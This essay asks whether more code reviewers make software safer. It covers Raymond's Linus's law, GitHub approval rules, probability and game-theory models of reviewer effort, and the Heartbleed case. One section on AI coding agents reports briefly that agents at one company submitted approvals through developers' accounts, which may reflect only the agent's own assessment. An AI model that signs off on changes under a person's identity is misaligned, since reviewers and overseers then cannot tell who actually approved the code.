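# The many-eyes assumption: do more reviewers make code safer?

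## What Linus's law claims and how code review works

Linus's law is the claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". A bug is an error in a program, and a shallow bug is one that somebody can find and fix easily. The programmer Eric Raymond coined the law in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay he first presented in 1997 about open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. He named it after Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. The law has since come to stand for a broader belief, the many-eyes assumption, that code is safer because many people can read it or because several people have approved it. Safer here mostly means having fewer vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker can use.

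In code review, other developers read a change before it joins a project. The practice is older than today's AI tools, but those tools have changed the demands on it. AI coding agents now write and submit whole changes on request, and several developers may approve the same change, each expecting the others to have scrutinized it. Whether the number of approvals then means much depends partly on what Raymond's claim was about.

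### Raymond's claim

Raymond contrasted two ways of running a software project. In the "cathedral", a small group works for months between releases, trying to remove every bug before users see one. In the "bazaar", the project constantly publishes unfinished versions and lets users find the faults. Around 1991 Torvalds sometimes released a new kernel more than once a day. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond writes that Torvalds was maximizing the hours people spent on debugging and accepted some instability in return.

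The formal version of the law is more careful than the slogan. Raymond wrote that, given "a large enough beta-tester and co-developer base", "almost every problem will be ..." This claim covers *almost* every problem, and it concerns people who work on a program or use it, including beta-testers, who run software before it is finished. A blog post from Microsoft pointed out that the original lesson does not mention visual inspection, although the word "eyeballs" in the slogan suggests people reading code.

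Raymond first wrote that every problem would be transparent to somebody. Torvalds objected that the person who finds a bug is often not the one who understands it, and he thought finding it was the harder part.

In a section of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* written three years after the original, Raymond (2002) explained why having more people should help with debugging. One error can produce many different symptoms, and several paths, some easier to follow than others, may lead from a symptom back to the cause. A developer who tries the paths one after another may well start with a hard one. If many people start from different symptoms at the same time, somebody will probably find an easy path early. Skill and knowledge of the code still matter most for simple bugs, but Raymond argued that for complicated ones, many people searching in parallel do better than a few searching in sequence,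 even if the few are much better programmers.

Coordination usually gets harder as a group grows. If every developer has to talk to every other, N developers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. According to Raymond, open-source projects avoid most of this work because typically only a core of one to three people coordinates closely, while a "halo" that can number in the hundreds works on separate problems and sends its results to the core.

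Contributors select themselves, so those who send in a plausible fix have already shown interest and some competence. They also differ from one another, and Raymond was explicit that the benefit of adding testers depends on this variation. Each extra tester raises the chance that someone's tools and habits fit the bug. He compared the result to the finding that the average opinion of a crowd predicts better than the opinion of one randomly chosen member. The analogy is loose, since debugging needs one person to succeed rather than an average.

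He argued that if Linus's law were false, a system as complex as Linux, with so many people working on it, should have collapsed under undiscovered bugs. In response, Graham Lee, in SICPers' *Linus's Bystanders*, cites a 2006 complaint that the project was adding bugs faster than it fixed them. There are also other explanations for Linux's reliability. Steve McConnell observed in *Open Source Methodology* (1999) that earlier generations of Unix, whose design Linux followed, had already exposed the errors in requirements and architecture. Linux's survival is consistent with Linus's law but is weak evidence for it.

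### One change, from pull request to merge

Code review works quite differently from Raymond's bazaar. Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to let customers attach a photo to a product review. She creates a branch, where she can work without changing the main version of the code, and writes 200 lines there. Then she opens a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review before it joins the project. On a platform such as GitHub, the pull request shows her colleagues which lines she added and removed, next to her description of the purpose. Automatic tests run on the new code, and she asks two colleagues to review it.

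One of her two colleagues finds an error message confusing and requests a change. She revises the code and asks for another review. Both colleagues then approve the pull request, which records their consent to merge it. Someone merges it, accepting the change into the project's code, and the shop puts the feature online.

Suppose, though, that one of the 200 lines saves each photo under the file name sent with the upload. An attacker can send a name that points outside the photo folder and overwrite another file on the server. The tests pass because the test photos all have ordinary names, and two people have approved code that contains this vulnerability.

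Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, reduce this process to phases. A pull request is created, goes into review, may go through one or more rounds of revision, and is then either merged or closed without merging. A change can also skip phases. For example, a developer can merge her own pull request before anyone reviews it if no rule prevents this.

An approval is weaker evidence of careful review than it appears. In *Who Approved This?*, a case study of the small company where he is technical lead, Manji (2026) notes that a GitHub approval consists of an account, a version of the code, a state and a time. One fairly typical pull request he describes changed 922 lines. It had an approval and a passing test run on its final version, and was merged 0.7 minutes later. GitHub's record of such a change doesn't show who decided to accept it or how closely anyone read the changed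 lines.

Researchers who study review from such records therefore use more than one measure. Review coverage is the share of changes that somebody reviewed before the merge. Review participation is how actively reviewers took part, measured by comments, discussion or the number of people who responded. The photo upload would have full coverage and modest participation, even though the flaw was still in the code.

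### Three things called "many eyes"

People use the phrase "many eyes" for at least three arrangements. The code may be public, so anyone can read it. A team may invite several colleagues to review a particular change. Or a project may block every merge until a set number of reviewers have approved it.

Code-hosting platforms can enforce approval rules. On GitHub, administrators can require a specific number of approving reviews before a merge, or approval from a designated owner of the code, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. When GitHub announced the option in *Require Multiple Approving Reviews for Protected Branches* (2018), administrators could require up to six reviews. GitHub's *Require multiple reviewers for pull requests* (2018) describes the option as a way to protect important projects from unwanted changes.

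Raymond's claim concerns public code. Citing it to defend an approval rule extends it to a setting that lacks most of the conditions his mechanism depended on. His testers numbered in the hundreds, chose their own problems and ran the program in hundreds of different settings after its release. Reviewers under an approval rule are usually a handful of colleagues who read a change because somebody asked them to, before any users have run it. A tester who traces a crash to its cause has found a bug, but a reviewer can satisfy the rule by clicking a button without finding anything.

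Linus's law could still hold for code review. Invited reviewers are given a specific change to examine, which making code public does not guarantee, and they can stop a flaw before it harms anyone. But that is a separate argument and needs its own evidence.

Even for public code, people often use the slogan to claim more than Raymond's text supports. The Microsoft post quotes a white paper, commissioned by the Linux company Red Hat, which held that a system is more secure when users "can inspect the code". The post replies that being able to inspect code does not mean that anyone inspects it. Microsoft was a competitor with an obvious interest in the argument, but the point is still logically sound.

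### What the assumption needs

Many eyes can make the photo upload safe only if people look at the line that saves the file and at least one of them recognizes that a file name can be used in an attack. The reviewers must not all miss the problem for the same reason, and whoever sees it has to report it.

Raymond's critics have mostly disputed the idea that people read the code. Robert Glass, a software engineer with more than 45 years in the profession, wrote in *Standing in Front of the Open Source Steamroller* (2005) that open-source developers read heavily the code that interests them and spend little or no time on the rest, and that nobody had data on how much code anyone reviews. He added that most programs serve users who are not programmers and could not read the code. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, makes a similar point in *Given enough eyeballs,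 all bugs are shallow*, writing that a huge number of users does not mean a large number of readers. Jeff Atwood argues in Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* that most people see a program by using it, while finding the worst security bugs requires knowing how the code works.

Reviewers can also read the code and still miss a flaw. A reviewer's detection probability for a given flaw is the chance that they notice it, and it can be close to zero if they have never encountered that kind of attack. Mike Bursell, a security architect, argued in *Review by many eyes does not always prevent buggy code* (2017) that few people are qualified to judge specialized code such as cryptography. He still thought closed code was worse off, with fewer readers and more pressure from the hierarchy.

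A shared blind spot is a kind of flaw that all the reviewers tend to miss, so their misses are not independent. Both colleagues in the example might believe that the shop's software framework cleans up file names automatically, and a third colleague from the same team would probably believe it too. This is an important difference from the bazaar, where Raymond counted on contributors who came to a bug with different tools and from different angles.

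Raymond thought that ordinary users report bugs badly. They describe surface symptoms, leave out important background and seldom explain how to reproduce the bug. A reviewer, by contrast, may notice an odd file name, assume that the author had a reason for it, and say nothing.

Group psychology is relevant to both looking for bugs and reporting them. Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less obliged to act because others could act instead. Social loafing means putting less effort into a task because it is shared. In the related bystander effect, people are less likely to help a victim when others are present. Lee applied this effect to open-source projects, suggesting that potential contributors may hold back because they know plenty of other people could fix the bug. He conceded that the experiments behind it involved people in distress rather than software bugs. Stenberg describes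 something similar among users, who expect that someone else has already vetted an old and popular project.

Extra reviewers may still help, and two critics proposed weaker claims in place of the law. In his 2003 book *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering*, Glass called the law a fallacy. He argued that the number of useful reviewers peaks at between two and four, and that people beyond that find further bugs at a much lower rate. McConnell wrote that leading companies usually stopped at five or six reviewers for formal inspections, in which a team examines the code systematically. He also distinguished speed from efficiency. Two dozen people who hunt for a bug for one day may well find it, but they use 24 person-days, while one person working a day a week for a month would use four.

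Glass and Raymond disagree less than they seem to, because a panel of inspectors all read the same code, while Raymond's testers each use the program in a different way. Glass's number is more relevant to approval rules, and experiments on team size have tested the idea behind it.

Stenberg's version of the law is "eventually, bugs are found", with the emphasis on "eventually". In *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs* (2015), he reported that the 30 vulnerabilities curl had recorded by then had been in the code for more than five years on average. He judged every one of them fairly obvious, though with hindsight. People had generally found them while looking for the cause of a malfunction, rather than by reading the code.

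That pattern fits Raymond's mechanism fairly well, apart from the word "quickly". It also shows a limit for security, because the search starts from a symptom and many vulnerabilities produce none in normal use. Thousands of customers could upload photos to the shop without a failure, and the first person to send a strange file name might be an attacker. Critics of the law most often cite Heartbleed, a flaw that remained in a widely used encryption library for two years.

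### When an agent writes the code

All of this assumes that one person writes a change and another reads it. An agent-authored pull request, in which an AI coding agent wrote most of the code, complicates that division. With GitHub's Copilot, a developer describes a task, and the agent opens a pull request, pushes its changes and asks for a review. The developer who delegated the task has the final say on what goes in, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025).

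That developer is often both author and reviewer. She chose the task and wrote the instructions, which is much of an author's work, but she did not write the code and may be the first person to review it. In repositories that contain both human-authored and agent-authored pull requests, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) classifies 25.9% of human review comments on the agents' work as commands that steer an agent, compared with 1.6% of those on the work of human authors. A reviewer who sends such a command is helping to produce the next version of the code she is reviewing.

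When GitHub counts approvals, it treats her as an author. She may approve the pull request she asked Copilot to create, but under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* her approval does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer must also approve it. Without this rule, a project that requires one approval could merge agent-written code that only the person who prompted the agent had seen. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) warns that letting the same party both write and merge a change may limit independent oversight.

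The rule works only if the platform can tell who prepared and who approved each change. At Manji's company, the agents had no accounts of their own and used the developers' accounts. The author field on a pull request showed which account had opened it, but not whether a person or an agent had prepared the change. Agents could also submit approvals through a developer's account, and an approval submitted this way might reflect the developer's decision or only the agent's own assessment.

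Research data can also blur the roles. Chung and Hassan sort pull requests by who made the first recorded code change and who carried out the merge. A pull request that one developer prompts, skims and merges alone is therefore classed as agent-initiated and human-approved, just like one that a careful colleague checked. They usefully distinguish endorsement, the visible acceptance of a particular change, from accountability, the responsibility for the code once it is merged, since a team can remain accountable for code that no person clearly endorsed.

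An AI reviewer is an AI system that comments on or approves code changes. Since September 2026, one such reviewer, GitHub's Copilot, has been able to submit approvals that count toward the number a repository requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. Where they turn it on, a project that requires two approvals may need only one from a person.

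## Models of group checking: when another reviewer helps and when effort falls

Requiring a second approval is worthwhile if the second reviewer often catches what the first one missed. Simple models from probability and game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) can show when to expect that. The numbers are mostly illustrations rather than measurements, but they show how much the results depend on each assumption.

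### The case for adding reviewers

Suppose that each reviewer of the photo upload has a 30% chance of noticing that an attacker can choose the file name. One reviewer then misses the flaw 70% of the time. If the second reviewer also misses it 70% of the time, whatever the first one does, both miss it 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so at least one of them catches it 51% of the time. In general, n independent reviewers who each have detection probability p catch a flaw with probability

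1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 0.3 this gives 30%, 51%, 66% and 76% for one to four reviewers. The second reviewer adds 21 percentage points, the third 15 and the fourth 10. Each new reviewer adds less because they can only catch flaws that everyone else missed, and fewer of those remain each time. Catching 95% of such flaws would take nine reviewers.

The formula also shows why Raymond's bazaar differs so much from an approval rule. If each person has only a 1% chance of noticing a flaw, two reviewers catch it about 2% of the time, but 300 testers catch it 95% of the time. For a flaw like this, a team would do better to find one specialist with a 50% chance than to ask 60 people with a 1% chance each.

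### When reviewers miss the same flaws

The formula overstates the benefit of extra reviewers if they share a blind spot, such as the belief that the shop's framework cleans up file names. Suppose nobody on the team can see 40% of flaws, and each reviewer catches any other flaw half the time. One reviewer then catches half of the remaining 60%, or 30% of all flaws. This is the same as before, so the results differ only with two or more reviewers.

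| Reviewers | Flaws caught if misses are independent | Flaws caught if 40% are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 4 | 76% | 56% |
| Upper limit | 100% | 60% |

A team therefore can't tell from a single reviewer's record whether its reviewers miss flaws independently or share a blind spot, but it can tell from the flaws that get through. If misses are independent, a fifth reviewer still has a 30% chance of catching a flaw that four others missed. With the shared blind spot, that chance is about 4%, because more than 90% of the flaws that passed four reviewers are ones that nobody on the team can see.

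The choice of extra reviewer therefore matters a lot. Suppose the team replaces its fourth colleague with an outsider who has a 30% chance of catching any flaw, including those the team can't see. The outsider is no better on average than the colleague, but the group now catches 67% of flaws instead of 56%.

Flaws can also be hard to see without being invisible. Suppose each reviewer has a 55% chance of catching any flaw in one half of the total and a 5% chance of catching any flaw in the other half. The average is again 30%. Two reviewers catch 45% of flaws and four catch 57%, almost the same as with the blind spot. But here the share caught can keep rising towards 100%, and 300 reviewers would find practically everything. Raymond's "almost every problem" is therefore plausible if the remaining flaws are only hard to see, but not if they lie in a blind spot that all the reviewers share.

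The 40% is not an estimate of how many flaws real reviewers share, but the usability researcher Don Norman claimed in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that backups are seldom truly independent. His example is the DC-10 airliner, whose three redundant hydraulic lines all ran through the same part of the fuselage. An accident that destroyed this part left the plane with no hydraulics. Reviewers can similarly miss the same flaws because they share training or tools, or because a pull request description misleads them all. An AI reviewer may also have blind spots of its own.

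### How much effort a team can lose

So far each reviewer has worked equally hard however many others there were, but reviewers may make less effort when they share the job. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches half of all flaws. Two reviewers who keep up that standard together catch 75%. If each relaxes and catches only 40%, together they still catch 64%. If each catches about 29%, together they catch 50%, the same as one reviewer working alone. Below that, adding the second reviewer makes the result worse.

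The break-even detection rate for each of n reviewers is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n), where p is the rate for one person reviewing alone. With p = 0.5, it is about 21% for three reviewers and 16% for four. Reviewers can therefore become much less careful before adding another does harm, although two reviews may then catch little more than one would. The margin is smaller when the lone reviewer is very thorough. If one person would catch 90% of flaws, two must each catch more than 68%, so each reviewer's detection rate can fall by only about a quarter.

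Norman uses NASA's Genesis spacecraft as an example of lost effort. It crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that the error survived partly because so many people were checking. If 100 people had each had just a 5% chance of noticing it, independently of the others, the chance of all of them missing it would have been less than 1%. So either most of them had almost no chance of seeing the error or they missed it for a common reason, and we can't tell which from the crash alone.

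### Optional review and the volunteer's dilemma

A team can also leave review optional. A developer might post a change in a group chat and ask any of five colleagues to look at it. Everyone benefits if somebody does, but only the reviewer spends an afternoon on it. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models this kind of situation and links it to diffusion of responsibility.

Let b be the benefit each person receives if anyone reviews the change, and let c be the effort of reviewing it, measured in the same units and smaller than b. Someone who reviews gets b − c for certain, while someone who skips gets b if another person reviews and nothing otherwise. It is therefore better to skip if somebody else will review and better to review if nobody else will.

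In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. This game has one such equilibrium for each person, in which that person reviews and the rest skip. Diekmann (1993) noted that a group usually can't reach one of these equilibria without coordination. Naming one person as the reviewer is a simple way to coordinate, and Meta has tested it in a trial.

Without coordination, nothing marks out one colleague as the volunteer. Suppose everyone skips with the same probability q. This can be an equilibrium only if reviewing and skipping are equally attractive, since otherwise everybody would choose the better option. The other n − 1 people all skip with probability q^(n − 1), so the two options are equal when

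b − c = b(1 − q^(n − 1)).

Solving this gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)). The probability that nobody reviews is (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)). If the effort of reviewing is a fifth of the benefit to each person, so c/b = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| People who could review | Chance that each one skips | Chance that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
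| 10 | 84% | 17% |

A lone reviewer always reviews, because the benefit b exceeds the cost c. In a group of any size, a person is willing to review only if there is a 20% chance that everyone else will skip. The chance that nobody reviews is that 20% multiplied by the person's own chance of skipping. As the group grows, each person's chance of skipping approaches 100%, so the chance that nobody reviews approaches 20%. Free riding doesn't benefit anyone on average, since each person's expected payoff is b − c, the same as for reviewing every time.

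Bergstrom (2012) showed in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* that the chance of nobody acting rises with group size even when only one of the volunteers has to do the work. A team lead who asks for volunteers and picks one of them would face the same problem.

But in the equilibrium where both reviewers sometimes skip, an expert can skip more often than a novice, which few teams would expect. Suppose the effort of reviewing offsets 10% of the benefit for the expert and 40% for the novice. Each person's chance of skipping has to leave the other indifferent between reviewing and skipping, so the expert skips 40% of the time and the novice only 10%.

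Experiments support only part of the theory. In a laboratory study, *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. But larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer at all, contrary to the prediction. They could explain this by adding some randomness to people's choices. If everyone has at least a 10% chance of reviewing, perhaps from habit or curiosity, the chance that nobody does is at most 59% among five people and 4% among thirty. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, reached a similar result in theory by assuming that some people dislike uncertain odds. In her model, small groups may do worse as they grow, but large enough groups always have a volunteer.

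Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, tested whether people volunteer less in larger teams, using an online workplace with more than 2,000 people. After rating user comments for hate speech, workers could volunteer to rate another 30. If anyone on a team volunteered, every member received a bonus of €0.90. Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered in teams of 3, 30 and 300. Workers were more willing to volunteer when their pay depended only on their own choice. Having teammates therefore reduced effort, but adding more teammates did not reduce it further.

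Workers who thought a teammate would probably volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of free riding. In a further experiment, the researchers told workers that the extra ratings served no purpose beyond the bonus, and team size did make a significant difference. Developers normally know that a review has a purpose, which makes the main result encouraging. But rating comments for a few minutes is much less demanding than reading 900 lines of somebody else's code.

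*Code Review Participation* (Kitagawa, Hata and colleagues, 2016) applies a related game to real code review. If both reviewers take part, they share the work and each receives b − c/2. Each still prefers to review only if the other won't. In the open-source projects Qt and OpenStack, roughly four out of five changes had several reviewers who agreed at once or settled their disagreement, and between 1% and 7% had only one reviewer.

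They calculated that the benefit of a review would have to be 8.3 times its cost to explain these patterns. This calculation assumes that the game is correct, so it can't confirm the game. A second reviewer also probably doesn't halve the cost, since two people who both read the whole change each do the full work.

### Required approvals and the choice of effort

If a project requires two approvals, neither reviewer can leave the review to the other. But each can still choose how closely to read the code, and the approval looks the same either way. A rule that solves the volunteer's dilemma in theory may therefore lead reviewers to free ride by reading less carefully, which is harder to detect than skipping the review.

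The economist Hal Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, examined how reliability depends on the effort of several people. He described three cases, using city walls as examples:

- **Total effort:** the strength of one wall depends on the sum of the work that all the builders put in.
- **Weakest link:** the wall is only as good as its lowest point, so the smallest effort decides.
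- **Best shot:** there are several walls and only the highest matters, so the greatest effort decides.

Code review is closest to the total-effort model when reviewers miss flaws independently. Suppose an hour of reading leaves a 70% chance of missing a flaw, and a second hour by the same person is as effective as the first. The chance of missing the flaw then depends only on total hours, so it is 49% whether two people read for an hour each or one person reads for two.

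Varian found that free riding is extreme in this case. Each person wants total effort to reach a certain level and is happy for others to supply it. The person with the highest benefit relative to cost wants the highest level, so that person does all the work and the others do none. If everyone has the same costs and benefits, adding people doesn't change total effort, even though the amount that would be best for the group keeps rising.

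The lone reviewer in the earlier example catches half of all flaws. If two identical reviewers split the same total effort evenly, each catches about 29%, and together they catch 50%. This is the break-even point described earlier, so in this version of the model, requiring a second approval divides the reading between two people without changing the share of flaws caught.

Larger groups can still do better in the total-effort case if people differ, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who finds careful reading easy. In the weakest-link case, these differences can make a larger group do worse, since it is also more likely to include somebody who barely tries.

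Parts of code review work like a weakest link. Reviewers may divide a large change among themselves, and an attacker needs only one file that nobody read properly. A project may also require one approval but allow any of thirty people to give it, so an author in a hurry can ask the least demanding of them. Allowing more people to approve a change is therefore different from requiring more people to approve it. The best-shot model fits reviewers with the same knowledge, when the most careful one sees everything the others would have seen.

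Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, gives a model that suits required approvals particularly well. Each member of a team checks for an error independently, chooses how much effort to put in, and suffers the same penalty if everyone misses it. A member's effort only makes a difference when all the others have missed the error, so it matters less as the team grows, and each member checks less carefully.

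Whether the team does worse than a lone reviewer depends on how much work careful review takes. Suppose this work rises with the square of the probability of detecting a flaw, so that going from 40% to 50% takes more work than going from 30% to 40%. If a lone reviewer would choose to catch 50% of flaws, two reviewers each catch 33% and together catch 56%, a modest gain. If a lone reviewer would choose to catch 90%, two reviewers each do so much less work that they catch only 47% individually and 72% together.

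Under Cheng's general condition, adding people helps only if a checker's marginal cost, the cost of a little more care, falls by a large enough proportion when the checker eases off slightly. Each person then has good reason not to ease off much further. The model alone doesn't show whether real reviewers meet this condition.

The order of the reviews may matter too. Varian considered two people who act one after the other, with the second able to see how much the first has done. The first may then deliberately do little and leave the work to the second. Overall reliability is the same as when both act at once, or lower. On GitHub, however, the second reviewer usually sees an approval and perhaps some comments, but not how much effort went into them. She may therefore do little herself, even if the first reviewer also did little because he expected her to check the code.

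For the total-effort case, Varian recommends making one person responsible, ideally whoever can prevent failure most easily. The penalty should equal the losses that a failure causes to everyone else. In code review, this would mean holding one suitable reviewer answerable for the change instead of everyone who approved it. For the weakest-link case, he recommends a standard of care that each person must meet. A team would struggle to enforce this standard if it can't observe how carefully people read.

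### When extra safeguards backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US authorities moved quickly to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons.

The first is that an added component can introduce a failure that defeats all the others. A second aircraft engine helps if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, an extra guard might be working with the attackers. In code review, giving one more person the right to approve changes adds this kind of risk, because an attacker could take over that person's account. Requiring one more approval doesn't, because it gives no one new power to let a bad change through.

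Sagan's second reason is shirking. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, explains the numbers in his example. One guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Under the detection formula, two guards are 84% effective together, three are 83% and five only 56%. With six guards, nobody does anything and security falls to zero.

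Bunn showed that this result depends heavily on subtracting 15 points for each new guard. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the group's effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is 5%, effectiveness climbs to nearly 100% and stays there for any realistic number of guards. Bunn considered the proportional version more plausible because many facilities employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently don't think effort collapses after the first few.

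He also pointed out that more colleagues can make each person *more* effective. Guards who would run from a fight they expected to lose may stay if they have enough support. Similarly, a reviewer might be more willing to hold up a senior developer's change if a second reviewer shares the concern, or might find a flaw because a colleague's question pointed them to the right line.

The third reason is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected. Norman gives the example of drivers who go faster once they have seat belts. In code review, the author might test less because two colleagues will look at the change anyway. If a second reviewer raises detection from 30% to 51%, the share of flaws missed falls from 70% to 49%. The author would have to introduce about 43% more flaws to cancel that benefit, but a much smaller increase would cancel the benefit of extra reviewers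 who add only a few percentage points.

Most of the models above leave out the code author's effort. *TrustChain-Review* (2026), which models AI-assisted code review as a game, includes it. The developer either checks the generated code properly or submits it with weak testing, and the reviewer chooses between a careful and a superficial review. But the game has only one reviewer, so it doesn't show whether adding a second would make the developer less careful.

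Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, applied Sagan's three reasons to a simulated generic security force. In an earlier version of the work, corrupt insiders made security fall as the force grew. Shirking wasted resources and made the insider problem worse, while overcompensation didn't cause a backfire by itself but left the system more vulnerable to one. Like Sagan's own figures, these results follow from the equations the modeller chose. In Cheng's model, for instance, shirking alone is enough to make a larger team less reliable.

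### What the models leave out

All of the detection figures hold only if reviewers report every flaw they notice. If each reviewer notices 30% of flaws but reports only half of those, each reports 15%, and two reviewers catch 28% of flaws instead of 51%. Reviewers may keep quiet because of pluralistic ignorance, in which people conclude that nothing is wrong because nobody else looks concerned. A third reviewer with a vague doubt about a file name could easily dismiss it after seeing two approvals.

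The models also count only missed flaws. Additional reviewers can raise mistaken objections, delay urgent repairs and use time they could have spent on another change. They may also teach each other how the code works, which could make later reviews better. Whether a second reviewer is worth having therefore depends on more than how many flaws they catch.

The game-theoretic models also assume that reviewers weigh their own effort against their own benefits. In Cheng's version everyone is penalized when an error gets through, but in a company the customers may suffer most of the damage and the reviewers very little. Reviewers would then put in less effort, even when working alone. Professional pride would raise effort, as the online workers' response to a meaningful task suggests.

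Bunn argued that people can't work out from theory alone how effectiveness changes with the number of guards, and that they should measure it. US nuclear plants stage mock attacks in which both sides carry equipment similar to laser tag. But the guards know when a test is happening, so they are probably less likely to shirk than on an ordinary night. Researchers can test code review more easily, by planting a known flaw in a change and counting how many reviewers report it. Participants who know they are in an experiment may also read more carefully than they would at work, though.

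## Heartbleed and Log4Shell

Heartbleed and Log4Shell were vulnerabilities in open-source libraries, which are code that other programs build on. Heartbleed, made public in April 2014, was in OpenSSL, which encrypts connections between computers. Log4Shell, made public in December 2021, was in Log4j, which records what a program does. In each project, someone reviewed the faulty change before it was added, and anyone could read the code afterwards. Yet it took more than two years for anyone to report Heartbleed to OpenSSL's developers, and more than eight for anyone to report Log4Shell to Log4j's.

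### The missing length check

Browsers and websites encrypt their traffic with a standard called Transport Layer Security (TLS). Setting up an encrypted connection takes time, so it can be worth keeping an idle one open. The heartbeat extension to TLS lets either computer check whether the other is still responding. One computer sends a short text, the payload, and a number giving its length. The other must send the same text back.

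Suppose a browser sends the word "hello" and the number 5. A server running OpenSSL stores the message in its memory and builds a reply by copying five characters, starting with the "h". The affected versions of OpenSSL did not compare the number with the actual length of the message. If an attacker sent "hello" with the number 60,000, these versions copied 60,000 characters and sent back "hello" followed by the next 59,995 characters in the server's memory.

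The length field has 16 bits, so one request could extract at most about 64 kilobytes. Attackers could choose how much memory to read, but not which part. Coding Horror's claim that they could view all of a site's traffic is therefore exaggerated. But they could repeat the request, and the memory might contain another visitor's password or the server's private key, the secret that proves a website is genuine. On 12 April 2014, at least two researchers independently stole the private keys of a test server that the internet company Cloudflare had set up as a target.

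The fix was a single comparison. A heartbeat message has 1 byte for its type, 2 for the length field, then the payload, then at least 16 bytes of padding. The corrected version of OpenSSL adds 1 + 2 + the stated length + 16 and ignores the message if the total is larger than what arrived. For the attacker's message, the total would be 60,019 bytes, while the message itself could be as short as 24. The heartbeat standard already required software to ignore such messages, and the man who wrote OpenSSL's heartbeat code was one of the standard's three authors.

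### From patch to disclosure

Robin Seggelmann wrote that code in 2011, when he was a doctoral student, and asked OpenSSL to include it. Stephen Henson, one of the project's four core developers, reviewed the change and added it to the code on 31 December 2011. OpenSSL released it on 14 March 2012 in version 1.0.1. Heartbeats were on by default, so the flaw also affected website operators who had never heard of the feature.

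Seggelmann denied planting the flaw. In a *Sydney Morning Herald* interview, partly reprinted in Hot Air's *Man who introduced Heartbleed security flaw denies he inserted it deliberately* (2014), he said he had "missed validating a variable containing a length" and that the reviewer "apparently also didn't notice the missing validation". In *The Independent*, he called the error "quite trivial" and its impact "severe".

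This account comes from Seggelmann, who wrote the code, not from the reviewer, and the word "apparently" suggests that he was inferring what had happened from the result. The project's logs identify Henson as the reviewer but don't show how long he spent on the change or what he was looking for. David Wheeler, a software-security specialist who analysed why nobody had found Heartbleed sooner, pointed out that the review also had to establish whether the new feature worked. A reviewer checking whether a feature works can easily overlook what happens when somebody misuses it.

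On 1 April 2014, Neel Mehta of Google's security team reported the flaw privately to OpenSSL. Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently and dates its discovery to 3 April. OpenSSL disclosed the flaw and released a corrected version on 7 April.

Two teams found the flaw separately within days of each other, after two years in which no one had. This suggests that the flaw was not especially hard for skilled people to find once they examined this part of OpenSSL. The timing may also have been a coincidence, or something may have drawn both teams to the same kind of code at once. Either way, the delay was probably due more to how few skilled people were looking than to how well the flaw was hidden.

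About 17% of the internet's secure web servers with certificates from trusted authorities, around half a million machines, were vulnerable when Heartbleed was disclosed. The next day, somebody used it to take about 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. About a week after the disclosure, attackers used it to break into an American hospital chain and obtained the records of 4.5 million patients. More than 300,000 public servers were still vulnerable in late June because their operators had not installed the published fix.

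### Who was looking after OpenSSL

The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) reports that Seggelmann thought the project had too few people checking its code. Only Henson worked on OpenSSL full time, for around $20,000 a year, and the other three core developers were volunteers. Henson had approved well over half of the updates to more than 450,000 lines of code. Donations came to about $2,000 a year, or less than half a cent for each server that Heartbleed affected.

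A separate foundation earned money for the developers through consulting, but it brought in less than $1 million a year, and the work was usually adding features rather than maintaining old code. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation, said the mystery was why overworked volunteers had not missed such a bug more often.

The companies that relied on OpenSSL faced something like a volunteer's dilemma over who would pay for a proper security audit. Robert Merkel, writing in *The Conversation*, blamed these companies more than OpenSSL's developers, because the companies had adopted the library without funding better testing. The lack of funding fits diffusion of responsibility but doesn't prove it, since a company might also have paid nothing because it had never considered where its encryption came from.

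Companies then coordinated quickly. On the night of 23 April, Jim Zemlin, the executive director of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, telephoned technology companies to ask for money. The next day he announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, to which thirteen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, had each promised $100,000 a year for three years. Heartbleed had just made the danger obvious, so the companies may have been more willing than a month earlier, but it still took one person asking each of them directly.

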